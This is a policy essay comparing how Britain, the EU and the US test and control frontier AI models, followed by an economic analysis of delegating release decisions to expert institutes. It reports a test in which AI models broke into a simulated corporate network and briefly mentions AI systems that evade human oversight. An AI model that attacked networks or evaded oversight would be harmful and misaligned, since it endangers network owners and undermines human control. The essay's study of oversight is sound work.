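Britain founded its AI Security Institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute's mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and it has studied more than 30 leading systems. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said it has over a hundred technical experts (Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*).

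The institute tests models by agreement with their developers, often before release. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit these tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. But the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model or to stop a release. It is part of the government, so ministers can ignore its findings or change its priorities.

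#### The warning about GPT-6 Astra

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports a test in which two OpenAI models attacked a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network had stronger security than the one the institute was using in April, and nobody had planted a way in. Both models broke in on every completed run without human help. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

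Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168. However, the test made the attack easier because the models' cyber safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended.

The report is advice, but it isn't cheap talk, because the institute described the test and its flaws, and OpenAI knew its own models well enough to dispute the results. OpenAI had already rated both models "Critical" for cyber risk, and the institute said the test supported this rating. The case therefore doesn't show what would happen if the institute thought a model was dangerous and the developer disagreed.

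The most visible response came from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency. Constantin reports that it told organisations to reassess how well they could withstand an attack. OpenAI had already released GPT-6.2 Astra, and the institute could not have ordered the company to withdraw it. The institute's advice was useful mainly to people with networks to defend, who could act on it without waiting for a minister.

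This report compares only OpenAI's models, though the institute says it expects to test models from other laboratories in future. While testing is voluntary, a company that cooperates risks an alarming report that a less cooperative rival can avoid.

#### Seventeen days without new models

In September 2026, the institute temporarily lost early access to the most important new models. Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked leading American developers to withhold them from the institute until US agencies finished their own reviews. Kelly (2026) noted the next day in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

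By 11 October, the US government was again allowing developers to share models with the institute before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. On 12 October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, after work with the developers and the US government.

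A foreign government had interrupted the work of a British public body by making a request to a few companies, and Britain had no legal means of restoring access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute should depend less on early access to models. They suggest that it help set standards for private testing firms and do more research on how to verify what AI systems and their developers do.

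A British law requiring access might not have prevented the interruption, because most leading developers are in the United States or China. A developer that objected could also keep its model out of Britain. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. Binding rules on AI may explain some of the difference between the UK and the EU, but EU privacy and competition law could also contribute.

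#### The Commons committee's ten gaps

On 18 November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party committee of MPs, argued that Britain needed more than voluntary cooperation. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) calls the institute's work invaluable but points out that the institute "is not a regulator". At present, nothing guarantees that the institute will see a model before release or hear about incidents, and no one has to act if its assessment differs from the company's.

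The committee identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The table groups them by what is missing.

| What is missing | The committee's gaps |
|---|---|
| A standard | Definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds |
| Information | Legal powers of access to models; independent verification of safety claims; evidence of safety before release; mandatory incident reporting; protection for whistleblowers |
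| Control | Controls on training, containment and use inside the company before release; powers to restrict or halt deployment; safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse |
| Redress | Liability and compensation for harm |

Half of the gaps concern information, which even a purely advisory body needs. Parliament could therefore fill several of them without letting the institute decide anything. For example, it could require developers to report incidents to the institute and leave ministers to decide how to respond.

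The committee wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to make the final decisions about which risks society should accept and which safeguards it needs. Research would inform those decisions. As in the regulator's example, one body would measure the danger, here the institute, and the government would decide how strict to be.

The institute can report that a model broke into a hardened network in 12 out of 12 runs, but the government has not yet set a danger threshold that would determine what should follow. Setting one will be difficult because, as Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs, people still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them.

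The committee made recommendations for every gap. Filling the gaps would require legal powers to access models, make developers report incidents and show evidence of safety, and restrict or halt deployment. The committee also thinks Britain may need to impose a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, give people new digital rights, make harmful misuse of models a crime, and seek an international convention on AI safety. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and the committee has asked for evidence on how to use that role to secure such a convention.

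The proposals are themselves only advice, because a select committee can't make the government adopt its recommendations.

#### Powers in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The government had already begun seeking some binding powers in a bill to protect essential services, such as hospitals and utilities, from cyberattacks. In early September, ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks (Howse, 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*). In October, the Cabinet Office said that the government would consider using the bill to protect services against AI systems that evade human oversight, and would also look at how to identify and report near misses.

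The UK government tabled an amendment on AI on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its purpose as helping the government find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Ministers would set the details later through secondary legislation, after consulting industry, and Parliament would normally have only a veto over that legislation.

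Smith, who opposes the amendment, reads it much more broadly. She thinks it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests, and penalise those that refused. If an energy company used a developer's model, for instance, the developer might count as one of its critical suppliers and fall under the bill. The scope of the power will depend partly on the secondary legislation.

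The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and four days later Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) still described the bill as going through Parliament. Under both accounts of the amendment, the government would hold the new powers. The institute might do the testing but would not gain a right to decide.

### The European Union: the Commission decides and the AI Office works within it

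Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models. The rules took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market when the rules took effect have until August 2027 to comply.

The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, though the developer can argue otherwise. Developers of these models must test them, reduce any systemic risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. They must tell the Commission within two weeks when a model meets the condition, but they don't need its permission to release it.

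Four articles of the Act contain the main enforcement powers.

| Article | Who acts | What they may do |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | The Commission | Demand the documents that the Act requires, and any other information needed to check compliance |
| 92 | The AI Office, after consulting a board of member states | Evaluate a model if the information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks |
| 93 | The Commission | Require a developer to comply with the rules, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
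| 101 | The Commission | Fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Act describes the first three powers as powers to "request" or to evaluate, but Article 101 allows fines for developers that refuse to cooperate or supply misleading information. The 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could have to pay up to €300 million.

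#### How the Commission could act on a dangerous model

Suppose a model can break into well-defended networks, and the AI Office suspects that its developer has done too little to prevent misuse. The Commission can first demand the developer's test results under Article 91. The request must state the reason, a deadline and the possible fines.

If those results leave doubts, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. The Commission can demand access to the model through the developer's programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. It can also appoint independent experts to do the evaluation.

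Under Article 93, the Commission can then require stronger safeguards if the evaluation raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It can also restrict the model or take it off the market where this is "necessary and appropriate". Before the Commission uses these powers, the AI Office may discuss the problem with the developer. If the developer promises to fix it, the Commission can make that promise legally binding and close the matter.

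Britain's institute could run a similar evaluation if the developer agreed, but it would then have to persuade the developer or a minister to act.

The EU's powers are also limited, because the AI Act's rules depend largely on a model being placed on the European market. They generally don't apply if a company uses a model only for internal processes that serve no outside customers and affect nobody's rights. The British committee's concern about dangerous models inside companies therefore partly applies to the EU.

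#### Who has the last word

The AI Office is part of the Commission. The Act gives it the daily work of enforcement and lets it conduct evaluations, but the Commission makes the formal demands, orders restrictions and imposes fines. The Office resembles a subordinate in Baker, Gibbons and Murphy's theory of firms, in which a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision.

No national government can overrule the Commission on these matters. Developers can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. The European Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission, but only by a two-thirds majority, so it could hardly use this power to settle a dispute over one model.

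The Act also provides for a scientific panel of independent experts. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must give the facts and reasons. The Commission may then investigate, but it doesn't have to.

The panel cannot demand information from a developer either. It must ask the Commission to do so and show why it needs the information. The panel is an adviser, but it has a formal route to the people who can act, which Britain's institute lacks. Because an alert must give reasons, the Commission would find it harder to ignore than an informal warning, although the Act doesn't require the Commission to publish the alert.

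#### Staff and first use of the powers

The Commission planned in May 2024 for the AI Office to have more than 140 staff, and in 2025 it reported more than 125. They include lawyers, economists and policy specialists as well as technical experts. The office also promotes AI research and its use in industry, and only some of its staff work on the safety of general-purpose models. The British institute has no binding powers, but it has over a hundred technical experts and may well have more people who can test a model than the AI Office does.

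Narayan gave a related example from the Industrial Revolution. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in British mills, but the laws achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created a factory inspectorate, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. The AI Office has far fewer companies to watch, but it must understand systems that change every few months.

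The office gets some of the information it needs through a voluntary code of practice. Developers that sign the code's safety chapter promise to give the office a report on the risks of each of their most capable models around the time of release. Most large Western developers signed in 2025. Meta refused, but the Commission can still demand information from it under the Act.

The first information requests came in August 2026, the month the powers took effect. Requests are the mildest use of those powers, and they are weak evidence of whether the Commission would withdraw a popular model or fine a large American company. Such a decision would anger many users and perhaps the US government, and the commissioners would consider more than the AI Office's technical evidence.

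### The United States: voluntary testing and compulsory withdrawal

The American counterpart of Britain's institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Like the British institute, CAISI tests models by agreement and has no power to demand them or stop a release. The commerce secretary and the President can overrule it.

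The U.S. government signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in 2024. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and updated the two earlier ones, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Axios called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first.

In June, President Trump signed an executive order under which developers would voluntarily share powerful models with the government 30 days before wider release. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reports that the order explicitly ruled out turning this process into a licensing regime.

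#### Export controls on Anthropic's models

On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. These controls restrict sending sensitive goods and technology to other countries or foreign nationals, and Congress did not write them to regulate the release of AI models at home. Gold says in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* that the models had caused fears in Washington and on Wall Street about their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic restored them on 1 July.

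About two weeks after the order to Anthropic, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few government-approved partners, and OpenAI agreed. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) quotes a memo in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases. OpenAI executives also said that the voluntary process promised in the executive order did not exist yet.

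The request to OpenAI was formally voluntary, but the government had just shown that it could force a developer to withdraw a model. As in Lohmann's model of central banks, the threat alone may have been enough. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI would have agreed anyway, since the company also considered GPT-5.6 as capable as Mythos.

The government later extended its influence over who could use the models. Anthropic and OpenAI each gave selected partners early access. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, two people told CNBC that the government now had to approve those partners. The White House described participation as voluntary.

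In August, officials met technology companies to finalise a review process for new models. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reports that the process would cover only closed models, which their developers keep under tight control. Open models would not be reviewed, even though a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. The British committee lists safeguards for such irreversible releases among its ten gaps.

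In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described the result as a licensing system in practice. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework. Outsiders therefore can't judge how much the results of CAISI's tests influence the decisions, or whether officials sometimes act against the results.

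Developers have little legal protection against an export-control decision. The main statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, exempts decisions made under it from the usual rulemaking procedures and the usual form of court review. A law that gave an AI agency express powers would probably expose the agency's decisions to more scrutiny.

The government could act quickly because it used a power it already had. But that power belongs to political officials, whose tests and standards are not public and who can reverse their decisions just as quickly, so developers have no firm basis for predicting what the government will allow next.

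#### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to replace this improvised system with written powers, but none had become law. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. States could still pass stricter laws.

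The proposals differ in what happens if the regulator does nothing. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model, so inaction would block the release. The regulator could delay a model without proving it dangerous, and a staff shortage could hold up safe models too.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, but the government could block a dangerous model. Developers would keep more of the initial safety decisions, and the regulator would have to identify dangerous models and intervene. If the regulator lacked staff, it could fail to stop some of them.

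The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside companies, giving the regulator the most direct view of what those companies were doing. It would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Developers would be liable if their models took unintended actions that harmed third parties, so judges and juries would decide some safety questions after the harm occurred. Most of the Act's measures would not start for 18 months.

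Under all three proposals, Congress would delegate decisions about individual models to a regulator in a department run by the President's appointee. The regulator's staff might be technical experts, but after *Trump v. Slaughter* its head would have little protection from a President who wanted a different decision.

### The bodies compared by power

The table shows the position in early December 2026. It leaves out powers that exist only in bills.

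| Body | How it gets access to models | Can it stop or restrict a release? | Can it impose fines? | Who can overrule or block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | By agreement | No | No | Ministers; developers can refuse access |
| EU scientific panel | Only if the Commission involves it in an evaluation | No, but it can alert the AI Office | No | The Commission can decline to act |
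| EU AI Office | The Commission can demand access for it | Only through the Commission | Only through the Commission | The Commission |
| European Commission | Legal power to demand access | Yes, on the EU market | Yes, up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | EU courts |
| US CAISI | By agreement | No | No | The commerce secretary and the President; developers can refuse access |
| US Commerce Department | Through CAISI's agreements | Yes, through export controls | Yes, for breaking export controls | The President; Congress, by changing the law |

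## Should governments delegate AI risk decisions? The arguments tested

A government that wants to limit AI risks has to make at least four kinds of decisions, and the case for delegating differs for each.

| Decision | Example | Kind of decision |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and thresholds | Which simulated networks should a model attack, and what score counts as dangerous? | Technical, on a scale |
| Safeguards | How strong must the misuse filters be for a model with that score? | Technical, on a scale |
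| Release | May the developer release this model? | Yes or no |
| Acceptable risk | What chance of mass casualties is worth bearing for the benefits of AI? | A choice of values |

The technical decisions depend on the choice of values, because somebody must decide how much risk to accept before anyone can judge whether a test score is too high.

### What may be delegated

Alesina and Tabellini (2007), in *Bureaucrats or Politicians?*, compare officials by what motivates them. A senior bureaucrat, such as a central bank governor, wants outsiders to think well of their ability. A politician only has to do well enough to be re-elected. In the model, results are the sum of ability, effort and luck, and the public sees only the total. If ability has variance A, luck has variance N, and both officials value their rewards equally, an extra unit of effort is worth

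A/(A + N) to the bureaucrat, and 1/√(2π(A + N)) to the politician

Suppose N is 1. If most people would do the job about equally well, so that A is only 0.25, the value is 0.20 for the bureaucrat and 0.36 for the politician, so the politician works harder. If ability varies widely and A is 4, the values are 0.80 and 0.18, so the bureaucrat works harder. Good results are then strong evidence of talent, which the bureaucrat wants to show, while extra effort changes the politician's chance of re-election less. Few people can test AI models well, so this argument favours giving the job to an institute.

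The model also covers dividing a benefit among three voters. A politician gives half to each of two voters and nothing to the third. Voters would prefer a bureaucrat if the law can instruct the bureaucrat to be fair, but if the law can't do this, cautious voters may prefer the politician. Deciding how much AI risk to accept also means deciding who benefits and who bears the danger, and there is no agreed definition of fairness to write into an institute's instructions.

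Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, is stricter about when to delegate. In *Unelected Power* (2018), he says expertise is necessary but not sufficient to justify delegation, because an expert body could publish advice and leave the decision to politicians. He thinks the best reason to insulate an agency from politics is that a government can't otherwise keep a promise the public wants it to keep.

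Dessein's case for delegation partly answers Tucker, but Tucker means published advice, which outsiders can check in a way they can't check cheap talk.

Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints Tucker's seven tests for delegating to an independent agency. Two of them, whether the legislature can oversee the agency and whether society can reward its leaders with esteem, depend more on the country than on the decision being delegated. The table applies the other five to AI.

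| Tucker's test | Tests and thresholds | Safeguards | Release | Acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the law specify the goal? | Yes, once acceptable risk is settled | Yes, once acceptable risk is settled | Partly | No, this decision sets the goal |
| Are the public's preferences stable? | Probably | Probably | Not for popular models | No |
| Is it hard for politicians to keep a promise? | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
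| Will the tools work? | Not reliably yet | Not reliably yet | Yes, unless people can download the model | Does not apply |
| Does the agency avoid big choices about values or who gains and loses? | Mostly | Within limits | Not always | No |

The case for delegation fails most clearly when the decision is how much risk to accept. Experts' estimates of the probability of catastrophe range from almost zero to 99%. Even if they agreed, the public would still have to decide how much risk to bear. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also leaves this choice to the government.

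In Britain, the government sets an inflation target and the Bank of England chooses the interest rate. This arrangement is harder to copy for AI. If Parliament capped each model's chance of causing mass casualties at 1 in 10,000, nobody could check whether an institute had met that target. Parliament would have to use something measurable, such as a model's success at breaking into networks. An institute that chose the passing score would then be making part of the value choice. Parliament could limit this by approving a few worked examples of unacceptable results and letting the institute design tests to match them.

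### The case for delegating

Legislatures are slow, and AI models change every few months. Lawfare argues that a regulator must be able to update its requirements without waiting for Congress or the courts. This supports delegating the choice of tests, which will need frequent revision. The argument is weaker for decisions about release, because political officials made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026 without any new agency.

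An agency may not be fast either. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) warns that creating one in the United States could take years. It would usually have to publish new licensing criteria for comment before adopting them, and support them with evidence.

Delegation also makes fuller use of experts' technical knowledge than asking for advice does. This matters most for tests and safeguards, because a biased expert's advice leaves out the most information when a decision has many possible options. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether to release an AI system, advice works as well as delegation if the minister and the expert have similar aims, so a minister who keeps that decision may lose nothing.

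Lobbying gives another reason to delegate. An earlier version of *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* finds that politicians do better than bureaucrats when small but powerful interests do not have large stakes in the outcome. A few AI developers do have large stakes in these decisions, so that condition isn't met. Delegating may also help because a minister who has promised strict safeguards may relent when a popular model is ready and a rival country has just released its own.

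Finally, an institute may work harder to understand models if its findings have consequences. Theoretical results are mixed, but in experiments by Fehr and colleagues and by Coats and Rankin, people without authority made less effort. An institute could be motivated to make that effort even without the power to block a release, for example if it decided which safeguards a model needed.

### Accountability and independence

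Voters can't remove an independent regulator that handles AI badly, as they can a government. Tucker responds to this problem in The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy* by requiring the legislature to hold a public debate and set a clear goal that people can monitor. He also requires the law to state explicitly any power to override the agency, and the government to disclose when it uses that power. Under these conditions, delegation is more accountable than having a minister privately telephone a developer.

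In the United States, by contrast, the government may struggle to make delegation binding. *The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026) proposes a commission of perhaps five members that could demand information, make rules and impose penalties. Sunstein sees a good argument for making it independent, to reduce political pressure, but after *Trump v. Slaughter* he thinks Congress probably lacks the power to do so. He suggests that a President could publicly promise not to dismiss members without cause. Nobody could enforce this promise, so it would protect members least when a President most wanted a different decision.

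Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, concludes from the same ruling that an independent board should write standards and auditors should check whether developers follow them. He models this on international accounting. Accountants set up a standards committee in 1973. In 2001 a board replaced it, with full-time members who had to give up their ties to firms. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board but not its standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

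But accounting standards govern how companies report their finances, while AI standards would restrict what developers may release. The *Frontier AI Framework* (2026) from ARI, an American advocacy group, says that the government must set binding minimum standards and make the final judgment on whether a developer has met them.

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes something in between. FINRA is a private, industry-funded body that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A similar body for AI could pay engineers about $1 million a year, which Congress would be unlikely to allow for civil servants. The President also couldn't dismiss its board. According to Claims Journal (2026), the Trump administration was considering such a regulator in July 2026, and it would report to the SEC.

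The board would not be fully independent, because under Thomas's plan a government supervisor must approve every rule and can replace inadequate ones. A President who controlled the supervisor could therefore block stricter rules without dismissing anyone. Thomas would limit this power by requiring the supervisor to give reasons that a court could review.

### An institute that knows less than the developers

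*Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) acknowledges that developers often know more than others about how to evaluate their models and what signs of catastrophic risk to look for. A government institute will make mistakes that a developer might not. The regulator's example can show how many mistakes it takes before delegation is no longer worthwhile.

Suppose the institute's bias is 0.1 and its tests reveal the true danger with probability p. Otherwise the tests produce a random figure between 0 and 1, and the institute can't tell which has happened. If p is 0.8, the institute's best estimate is the test result moved a fifth of the way towards 0.5, the average danger, so a result of 0.9 gives an estimate of 0.82.

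The estimates are spread evenly over a range of width p. Even an unbiased user of those estimates would have an average loss of (1 − p²)/12, because the tests are sometimes wrong. With a bias of b, the losses are

full delegation: (1 − p²)/12 + b²

delegation with the best cap: (1 − p²)/12 + b² − 4b³/(3p)

| How often the tests are right | Best advice | Full delegation | Best cap |
|---|---|---|---|
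| 100% | 0.0308 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 |
| 80% | 0.0533 | 0.0400 | 0.0383 |
| 60% | 0.0708 | 0.0633 | 0.0611 |
| 40% | 0.0833 | 0.0800 | 0.0767 |
| 30% | 0.0833 | 0.0858 | 0.0814 |
| 20% | 0.0833 | 0.0900 | 0.0833 |

Full delegation is worthwhile as long as the tests are right more than about 35% of the time. At that accuracy, the institute's typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is about 0.27, hardly better than the 0.29 of a regulator that knows nothing. With the best cap, delegation is worthwhile down to 20% accuracy. The cap should be tighter for a less accurate institute, falling from 0.9 with perfect tests to 0.8 when they are right 80% of the time. A cautious institute has little reason to choose extreme rules on weak evidence.

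An institute that takes every test result at face value is a much worse delegate. If its tests are wrong more than about 20% of the time, the regulator does better by taking its advice than by letting it decide, provided the regulator knows the error rate and can discount the advice accordingly. Above 44%, the regulator would do better to ignore the institute and set the rule at 0.5 than to let it decide. A legislature therefore needs to know whether an institute understands its own error rate.

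That is a real concern for AI. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026), say that there is no settled science of testing frontier models and that test results carry unreported uncertainty. They recommend that a new body certify developers' processes and continuous monitoring instead of a model's score on one day, and that it openly describe its early evaluations as provisional. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's regulatory proposals, likewise finds that most of the measurement methods, threshold definitions and assessor institutions do not exist yet.

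The example also assumes a simple kind of error. Garfagnini and colleagues cite work by Agastya, Bag and Chakraborty in which the expert observes only one of the factors that determine the best decision. In that case, either advice or delegation can be better, even when the expert's bias is small. An institute that understood cyberattacks but not biological weapons might be in this position.

Letting the developer decide would be attractive only if its aims were close to the government's. When the institute's tests are right 80% of the time, delegating fully to the institute gives a loss of 0.04. A developer that knew the danger exactly would give a smaller loss only if its bias were below 0.2 in either direction.

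### Capture, and mistakes about the bias

An AI safety institute can come to want what the developers want, perhaps because its staff hope to work for them or its budget depends on them. The campaign group ControlAI proposes turning these institutes into independent regulators with enforcement powers. It suggests that the American institute fund itself through fees from the companies it regulates, as the Food and Drug Administration does. Nguyen and colleagues see a closer parallel in credit-rating agencies, which took money from the issuers they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis.

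There are ways to reduce this dependence. Thomas would fund his body through a levy on companies that supply computing power, and give independent members two or three more board seats than the industry. He also expects developers to want strict enforcement against their rivals. The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes letting developers pay for shared testing equipment but not for the work of defining what "safe" means. It also proposes putting funding and access to models in the same multiyear agreement, so that a company couldn't quietly withdraw either.

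None of these measures reveals the institute's bias. Suppose the government correctly believes that the tests are right 80% of the time. It also believes that the bias is 0.1, but the true bias may be 0.3. The table shows the loss in each case.

| Arrangement | Loss if the bias is 0.1 | Loss if the bias is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |
| Advice, trusted as if the bias were 0.1 | 0.0533 | 0.0933 |
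| Full delegation | 0.0400 | 0.1200 |
| Cap of 0.8 | 0.0383 | 0.0867 |
| Cap of 0.7 | 0.0400 | 0.0783 |

Full delegation falls from nearly the best arrangement to the worst. Advice also becomes less useful, because the institute answers "high" about every product and the government sets the rule at 0.6 each time. A cap of 0.7 limits the damage from misjudging the bias. If the government is right about the bias, the loss is only 0.0017 higher than with a cap of 0.8. If it is wrong, delegating with the 0.7 cap is still better than deciding alone.

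A captured institute would probably have a bias in the other direction, towards weaker safeguards, and the government can guard against this by adding a floor. An institute with a bias of 0.1 and these tests never wants a strictness below 0.2, so a floor of 0.2 doesn't affect it. If the bias is −0.1 instead, that floor is the best limit. So if the size of the bias is 0.1, the law can set both a floor of 0.2 and a cap of 0.8 before anybody knows which way the institute leans, and the result is no worse than if the direction had been known.

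### Losses too large for a quadratic measure

Under quadratic loss, a rule that is 0.3 too strict is exactly as harmful as one that is 0.3 too weak. But a government can relax an overly strict rule next year, while a weak rule could allow a catastrophe that can't be undone. An average over many products is also little help in judging a mistake that nobody would survive.

One response is to count dangerous failures instead. With the same 80% tests and a bias of 0.1, full delegation produces a rule more than 0.2 too weak for 4.5% of products, compared with 22% under advice and 30% when the government decides alone. These figures exaggerate the advantage of delegation, because a government that feared such failures would choose stricter rules after hearing the same advice. But large losses are not in themselves a reason for the government to keep the decision.

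They do affect which delegate to choose. If the institute's bias were −0.1, full delegation would produce a dangerously weak rule for 8% of products, almost twice as many. When the worst outcomes are irreversible, it is safer to err towards a cautious institute.

They also weaken the case for a cap on strictness. A cap prevents overly strict decisions, which a government can reverse, but it can cause overly lax ones, which a government may not be able to reverse. A floor doesn't have this drawback, because the mistakes it causes are overly strict decisions.

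### Separating the tester from the decider

An institute that both tests a model and decides whether to authorise it may slant its tests to support the decision it wants. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes an arrangement in which independent bodies evaluate the model and a regulator makes the decision. If the evidence is inadequate, the regulator can require more tests or stronger safeguards.

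The bills in Congress would separate these jobs to different degrees. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts rely on independent organisations to verify models. The SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models inside the companies and let the commerce secretary block a release. ARI would have government examiners do the work until a market of private verifiers had developed that could resist capture.

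The tester's aims still matter when someone else makes the decision. A tester who knows that a score of 3 out of 10 will block a release can influence the decision by choosing easier or harder networks. The decider can reduce this problem by having the tester publish its methods before seeing the model, and by asking another laboratory to repeat some of the tests. Both are practical for a cyberattack test that takes hours, but less practical for a prediction about society in 2050.

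A decision-maker who can choose among testers could pick the one most likely to give a convenient answer. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues for several partly independent centres of control that watch one another, because no organisation controls everything from computing power to the final use of a model. An institute that could publish its findings without a minister's permission would be one such centre, even if the minister made the decision.

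### A power to halt a release for a limited time

If a minister decides on releases and the institute only advises, a dangerous model may be public before the minister has read the report. The institute could instead have the power to halt a release for, say, four weeks, after which the halt would lapse unless the minister extended it.

Suppose releasing a dangerous model would do $100 billion of harm, and each week's delay costs society $100 million. A four-week halt costs $400 million, so it is worthwhile if it has more than a 0.4% chance of preventing that harm. A permanent ban that gave up $20 billion of benefits would need more than a 20% chance. Evidence that is far too weak for a ban is therefore often enough for a halt. An overly cautious institute will halt some safe models, but each mistake costs at most $400 million.

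The law would have to forbid the institute from repeating a halt without new evidence, or the institute could turn a temporary power into a permanent one. It would also have to specify what happens if the minister does nothing. Letting the release go ahead makes sense for a model that the developer can later withdraw. If people could download the model and keep it, the safer default would be to continue the halt until the minister decided.

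Current American proposals would give emergency powers to political officials instead. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would let the commerce secretary order emergency halts almost as soon as it became law. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

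Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) says the bill would require developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. The weaker measures would help because officials may hesitate to act if their only option is a full shutdown. Rasser (2026) argues for such intermediate options in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*.

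A short halt by the institute fits most of Tucker's rules for emergencies, as long as the legislature has granted the power in advance. He would let only elected politicians extend an agency's powers during a disaster, through a formal and public legal measure. Sunstein would also write emergency powers explicitly into the law and would probably let courts review their use. A court may take longer than four weeks to rule, so the four-week limit would often protect a developer better than a lawsuit.
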